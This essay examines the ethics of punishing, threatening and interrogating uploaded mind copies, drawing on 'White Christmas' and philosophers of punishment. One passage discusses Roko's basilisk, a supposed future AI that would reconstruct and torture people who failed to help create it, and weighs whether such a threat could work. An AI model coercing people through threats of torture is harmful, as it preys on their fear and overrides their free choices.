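Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, doubts that subjective duration matters in itself, because he finds no account of subjective duration that makes this plausible. His summary, *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, responds to the common objection that a simulation's speed can't affect how bad a pain is, since someone inside couldn't tell how fast it was running. It compares two constant pains, one lasting a second and the other two seconds. We can pair each instant of the shorter pain with an instant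 of the longer one that feels exactly the same. In that sense nobody could tell the pains apart, yet the longer one is surely worse. If clock time is what counts, Joe's copy suffers for one day, Christmas Day.

One commenter replied that a faster processor clock only shortens the delays between a computer's steps, and that a delay matters no more than a spell of unconsciousness. The philosopher Derek Shiller, quoted in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), asks whether an experience lasts a thousand years if we pause the computation midway through it for that long. It is hard to believe that such a pause would give a copy in pain a thousand years of pain. Mogensen could say that a paused copy feels nothing, but he would then have to explain why the tiny pauses between steps are different.

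A prisoner's suffering also changes over time. She hopes for release, gives up hope and forgets what her friends look like, and a fast copy goes through all of this too. I think subjective time is the better measure for a sentence, but a court has reason to be cautious even if it doubts this. If it gives this measure only a 10% chance of being right, it should still expect a sentence of a thousand subjective years to be about as bad as a hundred years.

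A sentence takes away more than subjective time, however. Belshaw (2021), in *Punishment and the Body*, proposes putting offenders into reversible comas. Someone in a coma for five years doesn't experience the time passing but still loses those years. Belshaw thinks a week in a coma might be preferable to a week in jail, but that jail should probably be preferred for terms of five years or more. A court could similarly pause a copy. A copy that doesn't age would lose less than a human patient, but it would still miss five years of its friends' lives. If the court sped the copy up instead, it could experience a five-year sentence while only minutes passed for its friends.

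A court that ignored how fast copies run would punish them very unequally. Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, imagines a punishment called "truncation", in which a blade passes exactly six feet above the ground. It leaves shorter offenders unharmed and beheads much taller ones, though all of them receive the same sentence. Kolber is mainly concerned with prisoners who find the same cell tolerable or tormenting, and he argues that nobody can justify a punishment while ignoring how the offender experiences it. A court might answer that it isn't responsible for a prisoner's temperament. Hayes (2018), in *Proximity, pain and State punishment*, proposes judging severity partly by how closely the pains of punishment follow from the state's own actions. By that standard, the state is fully responsible for the extra years a copy experiences, because it sets the copy's speed.

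If a theft deserves five years, a guilty copy should serve no more than five subjective years, however fast she runs. Running her faster only ends the sentence sooner, which might spare her a lost job or a broken family. But at a high enough speed, she would be back among her clients in under three minutes, and would have served her whole sentence before anyone could hear an appeal. The court would have to hear every appeal before the sentence began, as it should before an execution.

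Belshaw gives another reason to limit sentences, which is that he thinks punishment is appropriate only while the prisoner remains closely related psychologically to the person who committed the crime. After forty years that relation may be weak, and a thousand-year sentence would have 960 years left to run. Roache suggests that centuries in prison might reform people who now seem beyond reform, but asks whether it would be fair to hold them that long for a slim chance of reform. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Altering Prisoners’ Sense of Time* (2017) suggests that merely making a sentence feel longer would be a step backwards from rehabilitation.

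### Serving somebody else's sentence

Roache's accelerated sentence punishes the offender only if uploading moves her into the computer. Roache recognised that uploading might instead kill her or merely copy her, and seriously doubted that philosophers would ever settle the question well enough for courts to rely on the answer. If the scan leaves Ana unharmed, her copy can experience a five-year sentence in three minutes while Ana sits in the waiting room, and Ana can then go home.

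Anyone who thinks the copy is innocent of the January theft will object that the state has imprisoned the wrong person. Roache points out that the requirement that punishment be deserved also protects the innocent, and that even people who value punishment for its results rarely accept framing an innocent person to deter others. Those who think the copy shares Ana's guilt will still object that Ana has served none of her own sentence. Two burglars, for example, can't toss a coin to decide which of them serves both sentences. Belshaw says that all of a punishment should fall on the guilty party, but Ana is at home. Even if Ana and the copy are one person in two places, that person has been free for the whole sentence as well as imprisoned.

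If Ana serves the sentence and the copy goes free, people who think the copy shares her guilt will say that a thief has escaped, while people who think it is innocent will be glad, unless the state made it for a purpose. For example, a court might start a copy to look after Ana's children while she serves her sentence. The copy loves the children and may well agree, but if it has to stay for five years, an innocent person is in servitude because of Ana's crime.

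A judge might try to make the substitution fairer by adding the copy's memories of prison to Ana's brain, but the copy would first have to live through the sentence. The Star (2025) describes a proposed system called Cognify, which would give prisoners artificial memories in a few minutes, so that they might feel as if years of punishment had passed. Such memories raise problems of their own, but if the aim is only for Ana to remember a prison term, they would achieve it without also harming a copy.

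### Threatening a copy

The state could also tell Ana that if she steals again, it will put her copy in a cabin like Joe's. If the copy is a separate person, it is a hostage, and the threat works only if Ana cares what happens to it, just as a threat against her sister would. Even someone who blames the copy for the January theft can't blame it for a theft Ana commits next year.

If a digital twin has no moral status, a state that threatens it is only threatening a likeness. Ana may find this horrible to watch, as she might if a crowd burned her effigy, but nobody is in the cabin. Johansson, in *Why unreal punishments in response to unreal crimes*, argues that punishing an avatar, the figure representing someone in a virtual world, can be morally required. One of his arguments is that we can't say exactly where a moral agent ends. This is somewhat plausible when a player controls the avatar,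 but Ana doesn't control her copy or her twin.

The threat is against Ana herself only if she regards the copy's suffering as her own. On Parfit's view, she has reason to care about that suffering almost as she cares about her own future. *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) takes the opposite view. It says that if scientists claimed to have uploaded its author but he didn't experience the upload's sensations, they would have failed. Someone who agrees would see the threat as directed at a stranger, which is still a reason to stop the state from carrying it out.

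The state could get the same deterrence from a bluff. Secular Frontier's *Retributivism, Punishment, and Moral Value* imagines sending the worst offenders to a virtual world for life, where each will be alone. You choose whether this world is a paradise or a wasteland, but everybody else will believe it is a wasteland, so both choices deter crime equally well. The author used to lean towards retributivism but can no longer find a reason to choose the wasteland. Similarly, a threat against Ana's copy would frighten her just as much if the copy didn't exist but she believed it did. If she demanded proof, the police could show her a convincing fake film. It is bad for a government to pretend to torture people, but it is better than actually torturing them.

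Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the forum LessWrong, involves the threat that a future AI would reconstruct people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it, and torture the copies. According to the MetaFilter thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, some forum members took the idea seriously enough to consider erasing evidence an AI could use to reconstruct them. Yudkowsky thought the threat wouldn't work.

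A person would fear for herself only if she believed that the AI could rebuild her mind from surviving records, and not merely make a digital twin, and that the rebuilt person would be her or would matter to her in the same way. A bodily theorist can reject the second belief at once. A Lockean may find it harder to dismiss, because the original will probably be dead by then and the copy will have no rival. Even a Lockean can ask why the AI would carry out the threat, since torturing a copy can't change what anyone did decades earlier.

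The threat could also work on someone who thinks she may already be a copy. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes an experimenter who tosses a coin before waking you. On heads she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each in an identical room, and on tails she makes none. If you give equal weight to every person you might be, you will be about 99.9% sure that the coin landed heads, though many people insist that the odds are still even. To use this reasoning against Ana, the AI or the state would have to make copies that relive the moment when she hears the threat, because a promise to make copies next week would give her no reason to think she is already one.

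### Getting a confession from a copy

The police in "White Christmas" use Joe's copy to get a confession that will convict Joe. In many countries, suspects can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. If the copy is the same person as Joe, forcing it to answer makes Joe give evidence against himself. If it is a different person, it is a witness, and courts can usually compel witnesses to testify. It could still refuse to incriminate itself if the law might hold it guilty too, so a clearly innocent copy would have the least protection from questioning.

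If the police could compel copies to testify, Ana's own right to silence would no longer protect her, because they could scan any suspect who refused to talk and question the copy instead. The right therefore has to cover copies that the state makes for questioning, whoever those copies are. The police can get answers from a scan only by waking someone who has Ana's memories, so a scan used this way is not like a blood sample, which they can sometimes take without consent as physical evidence.

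The case is different if the copy that Ana ordered to do her accounts is ashamed of the theft and goes to the police, because the police haven't evaded her right to silence. They should warn the copy that it may incriminate itself and let it talk to a lawyer while it runs at a speed that allows a conversation.

Anything the copy then says is its own testimony about Ana, even though it remembers the theft from the thief's point of view. Her lawyer could ask how accurate the scan was and whether anyone had edited the copy since. If Ana confessed too, the copy's account would do little to confirm hers, because both memories come from the same brain, and a hundred copies telling the same story would add no more. A digital twin's confession would be worthless as a memory, because the twin could invent a plausible theft as easily as it could invent other plausible events from Ana's life, such as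 her childhood.

Joe's copy doesn't choose to testify. It doesn't know that it is a copy or that the police are holding it. Matt, its only companion, is trying to get a confession so that he can avoid prison for his own part in a man's death. The five years are also a form of pressure. In the Gizmodo interview, Roache says that interrogators sometimes use constant or fluctuating light to confuse people about the time, which makes them more dependent and pliable. The five years pass too quickly in the outside world for anyone there to object, as do the six months that break Greta's copy.

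The confession is true because the scriptwriter made Joe guilty. Real police couldn't be sure of a suspect's guilt, and they could keep restarting an innocent suspect's copy until it confessed, just as a clinic could restart one until it agreed to work. A jury that hears only the confession can't tell how many copies denied everything. If the copy tells the police where the money is and they find it there, they have good reason to believe the confession, but the same is true of a confession under torture.

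The police might want to delete the copy once it has confessed. Deleting it would wrong the copy and prevent Ana's lawyer from asking it what they did to it. The police would have to keep it running, preferably on a computer they didn't control, and preserve the records of every other copy they questioned.
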